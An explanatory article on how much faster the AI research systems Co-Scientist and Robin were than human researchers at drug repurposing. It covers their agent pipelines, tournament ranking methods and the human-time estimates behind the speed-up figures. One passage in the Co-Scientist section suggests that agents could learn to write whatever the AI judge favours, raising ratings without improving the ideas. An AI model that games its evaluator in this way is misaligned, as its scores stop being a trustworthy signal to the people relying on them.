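# How much faster were Co-Scientist and Robin than human researchers at drug repurposing?

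## What are Co-Scientist and Robin, and what was claimed about their speed?

Co-Scientist and Robin are artificial-intelligence systems that read scientific literature and propose ideas for scientists to test. Google built Co-Scientist, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin. The journal Nature published a paper on each system on 19 May 2026. Both teams had tried their system on drug repurposing, which means finding a new disease that an existing drug may treat. Google's team looked for drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer, and FutureHouse's looked for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a leading cause of blindness. Nature also ran a news report, an editorial and an outside commentary on the papers. Much of the coverage was about how the systems had apparently done in hours what takes people weeks or years,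 though how far that is true depends on which part of the work is being compared.

Co-Scientist and Robin are each a group of AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as literature search or code. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the two papers, Co-Scientist runs on Google's Gemini 2.0, and Robin runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. All three models came out more than a year before the papers were published, so the speeds in the papers are those of early-2025 software.

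### What goes in and what comes out

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding drugs that might work against AML, and it returns a ranked set of hypotheses and a research proposal. In drug repurposing, each hypothesis proposes that a given drug may act on a given disease for a stated reason. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains that separate agents draft ideas, criticise them, rewrite the better ones and rank them in a tournament, in which a language model judges the proposals in pairs. Google intends the system for any science, but its published laboratory tests are all in biomedicine, covering AML, liver fibrosis and the spread of antibiotic resistance. People set the goal, decide which proposals to test and do the laboratory work. Google calls this "scientist in the loop", which Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed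 with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes as researchers regularly applying their own judgment to direct the system.

Robin needs less input to start, just the name of a disease. The preprint *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which came a year before the Nature paper, describes how the system produces a laboratory test that stands in for some part of the disease and a ranked list of drugs to try in that test. Researchers run the test and upload the data. An agent named Finch analyses the results, and Robin uses them to draw up a further list of drugs. This repeats until a person is satisfied with a candidate. For dry AMD, the candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

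Co-Scientist and Robin differ mainly in how they handle laboratory data. According to the press release, both systems interpret experimental results, but Ars Technica's reporter treats evaluating biological data as a step that Robin takes and Co-Scientist does not. This affects where each system could save time, because a tool that stops at the proposal can only shorten the work before the experiment.

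### Drug repurposing and its stages

An approved drug already has a maker, a price and a safety record in people, but researchers need a reason to try it on a new disease. That reason may already be published, scattered across papers that different specialists read, so the problem suits a system that is good at reading. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks a protein called BRAF. Researchers understood its action well by 2010, but found only ten years later, by screening large numbers of compounds, that it also protects hearing. This protection follows directly from blocking BRAF. The preprint also briefly describes lags of 22 years for ketamine, 13 years for KarXT and 5 years for leucovorin.

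These success stories were picked with hindsight. They show that useful connections can go unnoticed for years, but not how many other plausible connections in the literature would fail in the laboratory, or whether slow reading caused all of each delay. Still, they are fairly good examples of the kind of discovery Co-Scientist and Robin offer. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote Nature's commentary, observed that the hypotheses that held up in both papers largely recombine facts already in the literature, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), a report in the laboratory trade press.

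Not everything the systems proposed was strictly repurposing, either. One of Robin's suggestions for dry AMD was KL001, which Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, a statement for the Nature publication, calls an experimental drug never before used in humans. It therefore lacks the human safety record that usually gives a repurposed drug a head start.

A repurposing project has roughly eight stages, and two laboratory terms help in following them. An assay is a standard test that measures one effect, such as how many cells a drug kills. In vitro means tested on cells in the laboratory, not in animals or patients.

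| Stage | What it involves | Robin (dry AMD) | Co-Scientist (AML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finding and digesting papers on the disease and on possible drugs | System | System |
| Choosing a mechanism | Picking the process in the body that a drug should change | System | System |
| Choosing drugs | Listing and ranking candidates | System ranks, people make the final pick | System ranks, people make the final pick |
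| Designing the test | Picking an assay and writing a protocol for it | System picks and outlines, people write the protocol | System suggests, people design |
| Running the test | Growing cells, adding the drug, measuring | People | People |
| Analysing data | Turning raw measurements into a result | System, with instructions from people | People |
| Follow-up experiments | Checking the result and asking why it happened | System proposes, people run | People, who can ask the system for new ideas |
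| Animal and clinical testing | Finding out whether the drug is safe and works in a living body | Not reached | Not reached |

The order can vary. Robin chooses the mechanism and the assay together and then looks for drugs, because the assay defines what a drug has to do. For dry AMD, the assay measured how well cells from the back of the eye swallow debris (phagocytosis), so Robin looked for drugs that make them swallow more.

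Nature's editorial on the papers, *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*, cautioned that the systems had not worked alone. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's bolder announcement of the preprint, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) had written that people carried out the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

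The team's own preprint supports the editorial. Robin suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells from the retina, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. Robin's experimental plans were outlines that people had to turn into usable lab protocols. Finch relied heavily on prompts from field experts to produce reliable analyses. When the team later sequenced RNA to see which genes the drug had made more or less active, a person prepared the raw data before Finch began. Experts had also compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals by hand, and the team used their choices to write the instructions for the language model that ranks the proposals.

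These jobs are intellectual work that took somebody's time, so a count of the hours Robin saved has to account for them, even though each looks small next to reading several hundred papers.

### Working time and elapsed time

In this debate, "time" can mean either working time or elapsed time. Working time is the hours of labour or computation spent on a step. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a step or project to its end, including waiting.

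Renewing a passport shows the difference between working time and elapsed time. Suppose the applicant spends forty minutes filling in the form (the working time) and the passport arrives six weeks later (the elapsed time). Speed-up is the old time divided by the new time for the same stretch of work. If software fills in the form in four minutes, the speed-up is ten for the form but very nearly one for the whole renewal, because the applicant still waits six weeks.

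Both numbers are correct, and the ten would matter a lot to someone who fills in forms all day, but it would be a mistake to quote it as if it applied to the passport. The same mistake is possible with drug repurposing, because the two systems took over stages that are mostly reading and thinking, while people still have to grow cells and, eventually, treat patients.

Calculating a speed-up also requires a human baseline, which is the time people are said to need for the same work. This baseline may be measured or estimated.

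### The speed claims

The broadest claim, in Nature's news report *Teams of AI agents boost speed of research*, was that the systems had reached plausible answers to drug-repurposing problems in "a matter of hours". An answer here is a named drug with a reason for choosing it, so the claim covers the stages from reading to choosing drugs, but not testing them on cells. In the newsletter essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman takes the claim somewhat further, saying that the hours replace weeks or months of reviewing literature, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. Given the division of labour in the table, interpreting data fits Robin much better than Co-Scientist.

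The best-known figure for Co-Scientist's speed is two days, which comes from a microbiology problem rather than drug repurposing. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade studying how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. They had not yet published their answer when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the system returned five possible explanations, ranked by priority, within two days. The top one matched the team's own explanation, that some of these bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

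The two days are the elapsed time for one stage, choosing an explanation, which corresponds to choosing a mechanism in a drug project. The decade covers more, because the team spent much of it trying to prove the idea. Google DeepMind also writes in its essay that having the insight at the start would have saved the team years. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about what would have happened, and the two-day figure does not measure it.

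AI Directory, a secondary site, reports that Robin reviewed 551 papers in about 30 minutes of machine time, compared with FutureHouse's estimate of 540 working hours for a person. The number of papers matches the 2025 preprint, which gives 151 for the mechanism search and about 400 for the drug search. The claim covers only the time spent reading papers.

A second estimate for Robin covers more of the project. The Nature paper, as quoted in the trade-press report, puts the "total cognitive labour of a discovery cycle" at an estimated 872 to 937 human hours, which Robin cuts to less than two. Cognitive labour ordinarily includes reading, choosing, planning and analysing data, but not laboratory work. One person working forty hours a week would need about 22 or 23 weeks to do it, and five people who could divide the work perfectly would need less than five. The estimate therefore doesn't establish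 how many weeks a laboratory would have waited.

A 200-fold figure for Robin's time saving also circulated, but it is hard to attribute to any one stage because it matches neither pair of figures above. Going from 540 hours to half an hour is a 1,080-fold reduction, and going from 872 hours to under two is a reduction of more than 436-fold. A 200-fold saving would have to be based on a shorter human time, a longer machine time or a different portion of the work.

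FutureHouse also published one figure in elapsed time. Rodriques and colleagues wrote that a small team went from the first idea of Robin to submitting the paper in two and a half months. That period includes building the software, running the experiments and writing up the results, so this is the only one of these claims that counts any lab time. They gave no human baseline for comparison. The period also ended in May 2025, a year before the Nature version, which added tests in primary human retinal cells.

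## What did Robin do in minutes and hours?

Robin works fast both before and after a laboratory experiment. Before the experiment, it turns the name of a disease into a ranked list of drugs, and afterwards it turns raw measurements into a result. The most specific timing is for reading papers. *AI drug discovery systems could strengthen biopharmaceutical innovation* (2026), an article from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, gives half an hour for 551 papers, the same figure as AI Directory. The 2025 preprint contains no run times, but it describes the steps in enough detail to show where the speed comes from.

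### From a disease name to a laboratory test

A user starts a run in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. According to the instructions Ghareeb and colleagues published with Robin's code, the user types in a disease, here dry AMD, and can also set how many literature searches, assays and drugs Robin should produce.

OpenAI's o4-mini does most of the writing from then on. It first drafts research questions about the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues instructed it to make each question at least 30 words long, to cover both the biology of the disease and ways of modelling it in cells, and not to mention specific drugs yet. The questions go to Crow, an agent that searches the literature and returns a short summary for each one, although o4-mini is told that a 20-person scientific team will research them. Crow can draw on published papers, clinical trial reports and Open Targets,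 a database that links diseases to the genes and proteins a drug might act on. For dry AMD, this stage covered 151 papers.

o4-mini uses Crow's summaries to name ten mechanisms that may drive the disease and pairs each with an assay. Crow then searches the literature again and writes a report on each assay. The report covers which part of the disease the assay models, how strong the evidence is that this part matters, whether anyone has used the assay to find drugs before, and the assay's weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the reports two at a time and picks the better one, which takes 45 comparisons for ten reports. For dry AMD, the phagocytosis (debris-swallowing) assay won.

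The team told both models to prefer simple assays with a quick readout, but to give more weight to biological relevance. Laboratory time therefore affects Robin's choice to some extent, even though Robin does no laboratory work. A test that mimicked the disease well but took months would be at a disadvantage.

### From the test to thirty drugs

Once Robin has an assay, o4-mini condenses it into a short research goal and writes a new set of questions, half about existing treatments and half about the biology. Crow reviews about 400 more papers to answer them. Then o4-mini proposes thirty drugs and must explain how each would act on the disease and why the evidence supports it.

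One of the thirty was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called rho kinase. The researchers traced this idea to a single paper in Robin's search, which showed that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells from human donors to swallow more. A specialist in these cells may well have known that paper, but someone coming to dry AMD from another field would have had to find it among several hundred others. A fast, wide search seems most useful in that situation.

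The team also asked for compounds that a laboratory can buy, with catalogue numbers where possible. This saves time because researchers can order a compound instead of making it. Chemical suppliers also sell compounds that nobody has approved for patients, including Y-27632, so a compound that is for sale hasn't necessarily passed safety testing. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a summary of the work in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, mistakenly takes the requirement to mean that the drugs have passed it.

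Falcon, a second literature agent, then writes a longer report on each of the thirty drugs. Each report covers where the drug came from, what doctors or vets have used it for, how it works at the molecular level, what it should do in the chosen assay, and the arguments against it. Crow and Falcon both build on PaperQA2, an earlier FutureHouse program for finding and summarising papers. They differ mainly in depth, so Robin uses Crow to survey a field and Falcon to examine one candidate closely.

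Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges these reports in pairs as well. Its instructions give the highest priority to the strength of the evidence, also rank safety high, and count novelty only when the science behind it is plausible. This probably favours well-studied drugs. When the team ran Robin on ten other diseases, it ranked ripasudil third for glaucoma, although ripasudil is already a glaucoma drug and o4-mini's instructions call for drugs new to the disease.

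For dry AMD, the researchers lab-tested the top five entries on the list, according to the preprint. Rodriques and colleagues wrote in FutureHouse's announcement that they tested ten.

### How the tournament turns wins into a ranking

Robin compares every possible pair when it has 25 items or fewer to rank. Above 25, it picks 300 pairs at random. Twenty-five items form exactly 300 pairs, so no tournament needs more than 300 comparisons. Ghareeb and colleagues say they set the limit because of the computing and time a full set would take. Thirty drugs form 435 pairs, so the judge compared about 69% of them, and each drug took part in 20 comparisons on average.

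Counting wins would be a crude way to rank the drugs after that, because some would have met stronger opponents than others. Robin uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which also takes the opponents into account. The model gives each item a positive number called its strength. If drug A has strength a and drug B has strength b, the chance that the judge prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The computer works backwards from the results, searching for the set of strengths that would have made the judge's actual choices most probable.

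Suppose the judge is given three drugs, A, B and C. It compares A with B three times and picks A twice, and it compares B with C three times and picks B twice. It never compares A with C. The best-fitting strengths are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. They give A a probability of 4 / (4 + 2), or two-thirds, of beating B, and B a probability of 2 / (2 + 1), also two-thirds, of beating C, which matches the judge's picks. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

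Although the judge never compared A with C, the strengths imply that A should win with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. This is why Robin can skip 135 of the 435 pairs and still rank all thirty drugs. The example needs repeated comparisons because it has only three drugs, whereas Robin gets most of its information from comparing each drug with many others.

The calculation fails if a drug wins every time. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, shows that the best-fitting strength is then infinite, since a higher number always fits the results slightly better. An item that always loses gets a strength of zero. Newman keeps the strengths finite by adding a mild starting assumption about how often an item should beat an average opponent. The problem would matter little for Robin if only one drug went unbeaten, because that drug would rank first anyway.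 It would matter more if two did, since the results alone couldn't rank one above the other.

Newman also describes a method that finds the strengths over a hundred times faster than the traditional one in some cases, but with thirty drugs either method takes almost no time on a modern computer. The judge's reading takes up nearly all of a tournament's time. For dry AMD, the judge made 345 comparisons, 45 for the assays and 300 for the drugs. Robin saves the result of each comparison along with the final strengths, so a scientist who doubts a drug's ranking can look up which comparisons it won and lost.

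It's doubtful that all of this replaces human work. At five minutes a pair, 300 comparisons would take a person 25 hours, and most scientists would rather read the thirty reports once and sort them. The tournament is partly a method that suits a machine, and a laboratory would not otherwise have spent those 25 hours.

### How closely the judge matched the experts

The team wanted the judge to rank drugs as the experts did, so they gave the experts' hand comparisons to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and had it write the judge's prompt from them.

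On average, 7.25 of the judge's ten favourite drugs were also among the experts' ten favourites. Ghareeb and colleagues describe this as more than double what random selection would give, which is consistent with a list of thirty drugs, where two random selections of ten would share 3.3 on average. The agreement is decent, but some of it may be due to the judge's instructions, which came from the experts' own choices. The team does not report holding any of those choices back for the test. Agreement could be lower on other diseases or with other experts.

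The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When shown the same pair again, it picked the same drug 88% of the time, while the experts did so 61% of the time. The experts' rate is strikingly low, since choosing at random would give 50%. Perhaps many of the pairs were close, or the experts had no settled way of weighing safety against evidence. Either way, no judge could match the experts perfectly, because they often changed their own choices.

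A consistent judge needs fewer repeat comparisons to produce a stable ranking, but consistency is weak evidence of good judgment. A judge that always picked the longer report would produce a useless ranking despite being almost perfectly consistent.

### What Finch did with the measurements

Robin can analyse data only after people have run the experiment. For dry AMD, they measured the cells by flow cytometry, in which an instrument passes cells one at a time through laser beams and records how brightly each one glows. The beads light up inside the cell, so a brighter cell has swallowed more of them. A scientist uploads the data files with instructions on the kind of analysis to do, and Robin passes both to Finch, its data-analysis agent.

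Finch works in a notebook, much as a human analyst would. It writes code, runs it, looks at the output and decides what to do next. It has only two tools, one for editing and running code and one for submitting its conclusion. In the flow cytometry data, it had to separate live single cells from debris, clumps and dead cells, work out the average brightness for each drug, and test whether any drug had raised brightness above the level in untreated cells.

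Deciding what counts as a live single cell is partly a matter of judgment, so human analysts draw the boundaries in different places. Finch can also reach different results from the same data and instruction, so Robin can launch ten Finch analyses at once and combine them into a consensus. For the RNA sequencing experiment, the team used eight analyses and looked for genes that more than half of them picked out. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper about a different AI system for designing experiments, also describes Finch's output as a consensus over eight runs.

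A consensus helps guard against one odd run, but it can't remove a mistake that all the runs share. The team's fairly detailed instruction for the flow cytometry analysis named the software for opening the files and recommended a way of drawing the boundaries and a particular statistical test. Every run that used it would have started from the same advice. Somebody also had to write and refine that advice before the timed analysis began.

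Robin uses Finch's results to suggest follow-up experiments and to repeat its earlier search, which produces the next list of drugs. The RNA sequencing was one of its suggestions, and ripasudil came from its second list.

### Why these steps take so little time

Most of the tasks within a step do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Crow can research the tenth question without knowing the answer to the ninth, and Falcon can write about one drug while it writes about the other twenty-nine. Suppose, for illustration, that a Falcon report takes five minutes. Thirty reports would take two and a half hours if written one after another, but five minutes if written at the same time, with the same total working time. Similarly, ten Finch analyses run together use about ten times the computing of one, but finish when the slowest of them does.

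In their statement for the Nature publication, Ghareeb and colleagues say that agents working in parallel do research tasks "at a scale impossible for humans working alone". A team of people can also divide up reading, but few laboratories have thirty scientists free for an afternoon, and those scientists would then need more time to tell each other what they had found. Robin's agents pass on written reports, which o4-mini or the judge can use immediately.

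The steps still have to happen in order. Robin can't rank the assays before Crow has reported on them, and it can't look for drugs until it has chosen an assay. Getting from the disease name to the ranked list takes roughly ten such steps, and adding more copies of Crow or Falcon doesn't shorten that sequence.

In the preprint's experiments, Robin was an agent that could choose which tool to call next, but it almost always called them in the same order. The researchers therefore rewrote it as a notebook with a fixed workflow, which they found more stable and easier to use. This suggests that there was more or less one sensible order in which to use the tools people had built, and that Robin's speed came from how quickly its agents completed each step and owed little to planning during a run.

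An outside user might not get the same speed. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that Crow and Falcon are proprietary, and Robin reaches them through FutureHouse's online service. When FutureHouse released the code, it warned that the settings from the paper exceeded the free-use limits. Robin can have thirty reports written in parallel only if the service accepts thirty requests at once.

The models matter too, since o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are several generations old by late 2026. Robin's code lets the user replace o4-mini by changing a setting. A newer model would probably improve the proposals more than the running time, and it could be slower if it reasoned longer about each one.

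No step in Robin's run before the experiment has to wait for a physical process. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer immediately and at almost no cost. Robin can rank thirty drugs in one sitting because its judge compares written reports rather than testing the drugs. A high score means that the written case for a drug looks strong, but the researchers still had to test the drugs on living cells to find out whether any worked.

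## What did Co-Scientist do in hours and days?

Co-Scientist and Robin both rank proposals by comparing written arguments. Robin goes through its steps once before an experiment and ends with a ranked list of drugs, while Co-Scientist keeps proposing, criticising and rewriting hypotheses for as long as its users let it run. Google's researchers expect its results to improve the longer it runs. A running time of hours or days therefore depends on how long people chose to wait as well as on how fast the system works.

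### From a research goal to a queue of tasks

A scientist types in a goal and can add preferences and restrictions, such as using only approved drugs. Co-Scientist turns this into a plan for what to look for and how to judge hypotheses. By default, it looks for hypotheses that fit the goal, are plausible and new, and can be tested in a laboratory.

A supervisor agent breaks the plan into small tasks, such as reviewing one hypothesis or comparing two, and puts them in a queue. Other agents work on these in parallel, so a slow literature search doesn't delay the other tasks. Google DeepMind describes the supervisor as an adaptive planner that can explore several lines of inquiry at once, whereas Robin's researchers ended up giving Robin a fixed order of steps.

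The supervisor tracks how many hypotheses still need a review, how the tournament is going, and whether new or rewritten ideas are doing better, then uses this to decide which agents get more work. For example, if rewritten ideas keep beating new ones, it can order more rewrites. It also saves its progress, so a run that crashes on its second day can pick up where it stopped.

### What happens to a hypothesis

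Most hypotheses begin with the generation agent, which searches the web for papers and proposes ideas that build on them. It can also simulate a discussion among experts and use the hypothesis they reach, or look for an unproven assumption that, if true, would provide a way to reach the goal.

The reflection agent then reviews the hypothesis. It first rejects hypotheses with obvious faults, without searching the literature. It can then review the rest more fully against published work, and split a hypothesis into its assumptions to check each one separately. For example, the claim that a drug will kill AML cells by blocking a certain protein assumes that the drug blocks the protein at a dose people can tolerate, that AML cells contain the protein, and that they die without it. If the cells can live without the protein, the hypothesis is wrong even if the other two assumptions are true.

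According to Google DeepMind, Co-Scientist spends most of its computation on verifying hypotheses. It searches the web and specialist databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like compounds and their measured effects, and UniProt, which covers proteins. A scientist who stops a run early probably gets less checking as well as fewer ideas.

A proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are and groups them, which helps keep the search broad by showing which proposals are the same idea in different words. The ranking agent then runs the tournament, and the evolution agent tries to improve the hypotheses that do well. It may combine two of them, simplify one, look up evidence for a weak step in the reasoning, or try something quite different.

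The evolution agent enters each rewrite in the tournament as a separate hypothesis and never overwrites the original. The new version has to win its own comparisons, so a bad rewrite can't replace a good idea. However, every attempted improvement adds another hypothesis to review and compare.

Finally, a meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and looks for recurring faults. If many proposals ignore a drug's side effects, for example, it can add a warning to the other agents' instructions for the next round. This lets Co-Scientist improve during a run without anyone retraining Gemini. At the end, the same agent writes an overview of the most promising directions, with reasons and suggested experiments.

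The scientist can wait for that overview or join in earlier by reviewing hypotheses, adding some, or changing the goal. Measuring only the computer's running time would leave out the time the scientist spends on this work.

### How a debate changes a rating

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner from each. For highly ranked hypotheses, it writes a debate of several turns about which idea is newer, more likely to be correct and easier to test. It gives lower-ranked ones a single short comparison, which saves computing on ideas that are unlikely to reach the final list.

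The ratings give each hypothesis an expected chance of winning before the debate starts. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the debate, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from that expectation:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − P)

P is the chance from the first formula, and S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. K is a fixed number that limits how far one result can move a rating. Chess organisations have often used 32, which will do for an example.

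Suppose A is new, with a rating of 1,200, and B has risen to 1,400. The first formula gives A a 24% chance of winning. If A wins the debate anyway, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and B loses the same number. Their new ratings are 1,224 and 1,376. If B had won, as expected, it would have gained only about 8 points, and A would have lost the same number.

Elo is closely related to Robin's method. If a hypothesis's strength is defined as 10^(rating/400), the first formula becomes a / (a + b), where a and b are the strengths of the two hypotheses, which is the formula Robin uses. Robin collects all its comparisons and then finds the strengths that fit them best, while Elo adjusts two ratings after every debate. Elo therefore suits a tournament that new hypotheses keep joining, because the ranking is available without waiting for a final round. However, a new hypothesis's rating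 means little until it has been through several debates, and the order of the debates affects the ratings somewhat.

Co-Scientist also has to choose which pairs of hypotheses to debate. Google DeepMind writes that the system can explore thousands of research directions, and even 1,000 hypotheses would form 499,500 pairs. The ranking agent prioritises pairs of similar hypotheses, and includes new and highly ranked hypotheses in more debates. Comparing similar hypotheses is useful because it forces a choice between, say, two drugs that act on the same protein.

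### What a longer run buys

With more time, the system can run more rounds of this cycle. Researchers call this general approach test-time compute, meaning computation that a model uses while answering a question rather than during training. A short run might produce a few dozen hypotheses with one review each, while a long one could produce hundreds, some of them rewritten several times and still standing after many debates. Both would return a ranked list, so the system can give an answer very quickly, but the time it takes to produce an answer worth testing is a more useful measure.

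Google's team tested whether the extra time helps. They took 203 research goals that people had entered into Co-Scientist, split each run into ten equal periods, and tracked the rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten. Both kept rising as the runs went on, so by Co-Scientist's own measure, its hypotheses were still improving late on.

The test doesn't show how many hours a good answer needs, because it measures time as a fraction of each run. A tenth of a short run counts the same as a tenth of a long one. The test also relies on Elo ratings, which Co-Scientist assigns to its own hypotheses. Google's researchers acknowledge that these ratings don't come from an independent check of which hypotheses are correct.

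The top ratings can also rise without any idea getting better. A hypothesis that beats average opponents three times out of four should eventually settle near 1,391, the rating at which the formula gives it a 75% chance against an opponent rated 1,200. After only four debates, with three wins and one loss, it would still be at roughly 1,230. The later rating is higher only because the hypothesis has been in more debates. It's unclear how much of the rise over the 203 goals came from this effect.

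A related problem is that the same family of models writes the hypotheses and judges them. The meta-review agent also gives the other agents feedback on the faults that repeatedly make hypotheses lose debates. This feedback should improve the hypotheses if the judge is right about the faults, but it could equally train the agents to write in a way that the judge favors, and ratings would go up in either case.

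The team tested the Elo ratings on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was right about 78% of the time. But each of these questions has one right answer that experts already know, and it may be much harder to judge whether an untested drug will work.

### Could a faster model have done as well?

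Co-Scientist can also be compared with other AI models, which a scientist could ask for a hypothesis without waiting for a tournament. Seven biomedical experts put together 15 difficult research goals and wrote down their own best guesses at the solutions. Google's team then used Elo ratings again to compare Co-Scientist's hypotheses with the experts' guesses and with answers from several leading models of early 2025. Co-Scientist's best hypotheses moved ahead of the others as it used more computation.

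Two of the newer models came fairly close, though: OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini set to reason at length, and DeepSeek's R1. The team described both as competitive while using much less computation and reasoning time. A scientist in a hurry might have been better off using one of them, getting most of the benefit in a small part of the time.

Human experts also compared the outputs for 11 of the 15 goals and, on average, liked Co-Scientist's best. This is some evidence in Co-Scientist's favour that doesn't depend on the system's own judge, but the sample is small, and experts preferring a proposal doesn't show that it would work when tested.

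The comparison matters for the speed claims because it separates two advantages of Co-Scientist. Like any good language model, Co-Scientist can read and suggest ideas far faster than a person can. Its tournament may also improve the quality of those ideas by running for longer, which makes Co-Scientist slow compared with a single answer from o3-mini-high.

The 2025 comparison might come out differently now, because Co-Scientist can use a newer version of Gemini and the competing models have also advanced by several generations. A stronger model might need fewer rounds to reach a hypothesis of the same quality, or it might make better use of a long run, but we can't tell which from the 2025 results.

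### The search for leukaemia drugs

For drug repurposing, Google's team began with a much larger search than Robin's for dry AMD. They had Co-Scientist consider 78,200 possible combinations of about 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, including AML.

A search of this size is feasible partly because each hypothesis has a simple form. Ars Technica describes both systems' hypotheses as "largely straightforward". Co-Scientist can consider one drug without knowing the result for another, so its work can be divided as easily as Robin's thirty drug reports were. A question such as why AML returns after treatment would be harder to divide this way.

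The size of the search also makes it hard to compare with human work. An oncologist looking for a new AML drug would start from what goes wrong in AML cells and think of drugs that act on it, rather than read about all 2,300 approved drugs. This is much quicker but could miss a drug that nobody connects with cancer. Co-Scientist's search therefore replaces some human work but also does work that no laboratory would have attempted.

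The team used both Co-Scientist's own scores and the Cancer Dependency Map, a public collection of data on which genes different cancer cells need to survive. If AML cells depend heavily on the gene for a drug's target, that is a reason to take the drug more seriously. The system could draw on this data in moments because other scientists had already spent years producing it in the laboratory.

Google's team then showed the 30 top candidates for AML to oncologists, who chose five to test in the laboratory. The computer had done most of the narrowing by cutting the list from 2,300 drugs to 30, or about 1.3%. But the oncologists' final cut had the largest effect on laboratory resources, since every drug tested uses cells, materials and staff time.

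The five included binimetinib, which doctors already use for melanoma, and pacritinib, which they use for myelofibrosis, a bone marrow disease. Both are plausible candidates for AML, because binimetinib blocks a growth signal that is overactive in many cancers and pacritinib acts on FLT3, a protein that is often faulty in AML. A specialist could have proposed either drug, although perhaps not while also considering the other 2,298. Some of the candidates later reduced the survival of AML cells in vitro.

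### A second search for less obvious drugs

A drug that other scientists have already tried on AML cells is a safer choice for lab tests but a weaker example of discovery. The team therefore ran a second search limited to drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence for AML, meaning no results from cells or animals. From this search, experts chose leflunomide, nanvuranlat and KIRA6 to test.

Leflunomide is an approved treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, so using it for AML would be repurposing in the ordinary sense. Nanvuranlat, by contrast, is an experimental cancer drug that has been through some clinical trials, and KIRA6 is a laboratory compound that blocks a protein involved in how cells cope with stress. Like KL001, which Robin suggested, KIRA6 has no safety record in patients.

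The restriction to drugs without earlier evidence also makes the search harder to check. Even a wide search can't rule out earlier evidence, because the relevant experiment may be in a supplement, behind a paywall or under an older name for the drug. A careful laboratory would want a person to repeat the search before claiming that an idea is new.

### Where "hours" comes from

Google DeepMind's account gives no running time for either AML search. The claim that the drug-repurposing answers took hours is based on Nature's news report, which gave "a matter of hours" for both systems together. The better-known figure of two days comes from the bacterial resistance problem, and there is no particular reason to think a search through thousands of drugs would take the same time.

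Even an exact number of hours would be hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power the team used, since more machines can finish the same search sooner. Google has far more computing power than most laboratories, so its running times may not be a good guide to theirs. Individual researchers can register for Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool that gives them access to Co-Scientist, but its speed will depend partly on how much computing power Google allows each of them.

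The hours also probably leave out the time people spent setting up the searches and reviewing the results. Someone had to choose the 2,300 drugs and 34 cancers, write the goal, and realise after the first search that a second one with a stricter rule was worth running. The oncologists then had to read the results. If each candidate took twenty minutes, a list of thirty would take one oncologist ten hours, which could easily be longer than the search itself.

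## How was the human time estimated, and is the comparison fair?

The speed claims compare the time each AI system took with an estimate of the time people would have needed. Neither FutureHouse nor Google timed a team of specialists on the same problem. Each speed-up therefore depends on assumptions about what people would have done, and different but equally reasonable assumptions can change the result tenfold.

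### An hour per paper

In Robin's best-known comparison, it took half an hour to read 551 papers that would take a human 540 hours, a speed-up of 1,080 times. AI Directory attributes the 540-hour figure to FutureHouse. That is 59 minutes per paper, so FutureHouse probably just allowed about an hour for each. One person reading forty hours a week would need 13.5 weeks.

An hour is reasonable for reading a biology paper carefully, including its methods and figures. It seems too long as an average for everything a literature search turns up, because people usually reject a paper after reading its abstract. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 551 abstracts and an hour on each of the fifty most useful-looking papers, the total would be about 68 hours, or less than two working weeks, and Robin's speed-up would fall to about 137. This may be closer to what Robin does, since its survey agent,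 Crow, also reads to answer particular questions and returns short summaries.

FutureHouse has made this kind of estimate before, on quite different assumptions. An earlier FutureHouse program, WikiCrow, wrote encyclopaedia-style articles on 15,616 human genes, drawing on 871,000 papers it had identified as relevant. FutureHouse estimated that an expert would have needed about 60,000 hours to do this. That works out to about four minutes per paper, including the time to write the articles. At the same rate, a person would get through Robin's 551 papers in 38 hours, and the speed-up would be 76-fold.

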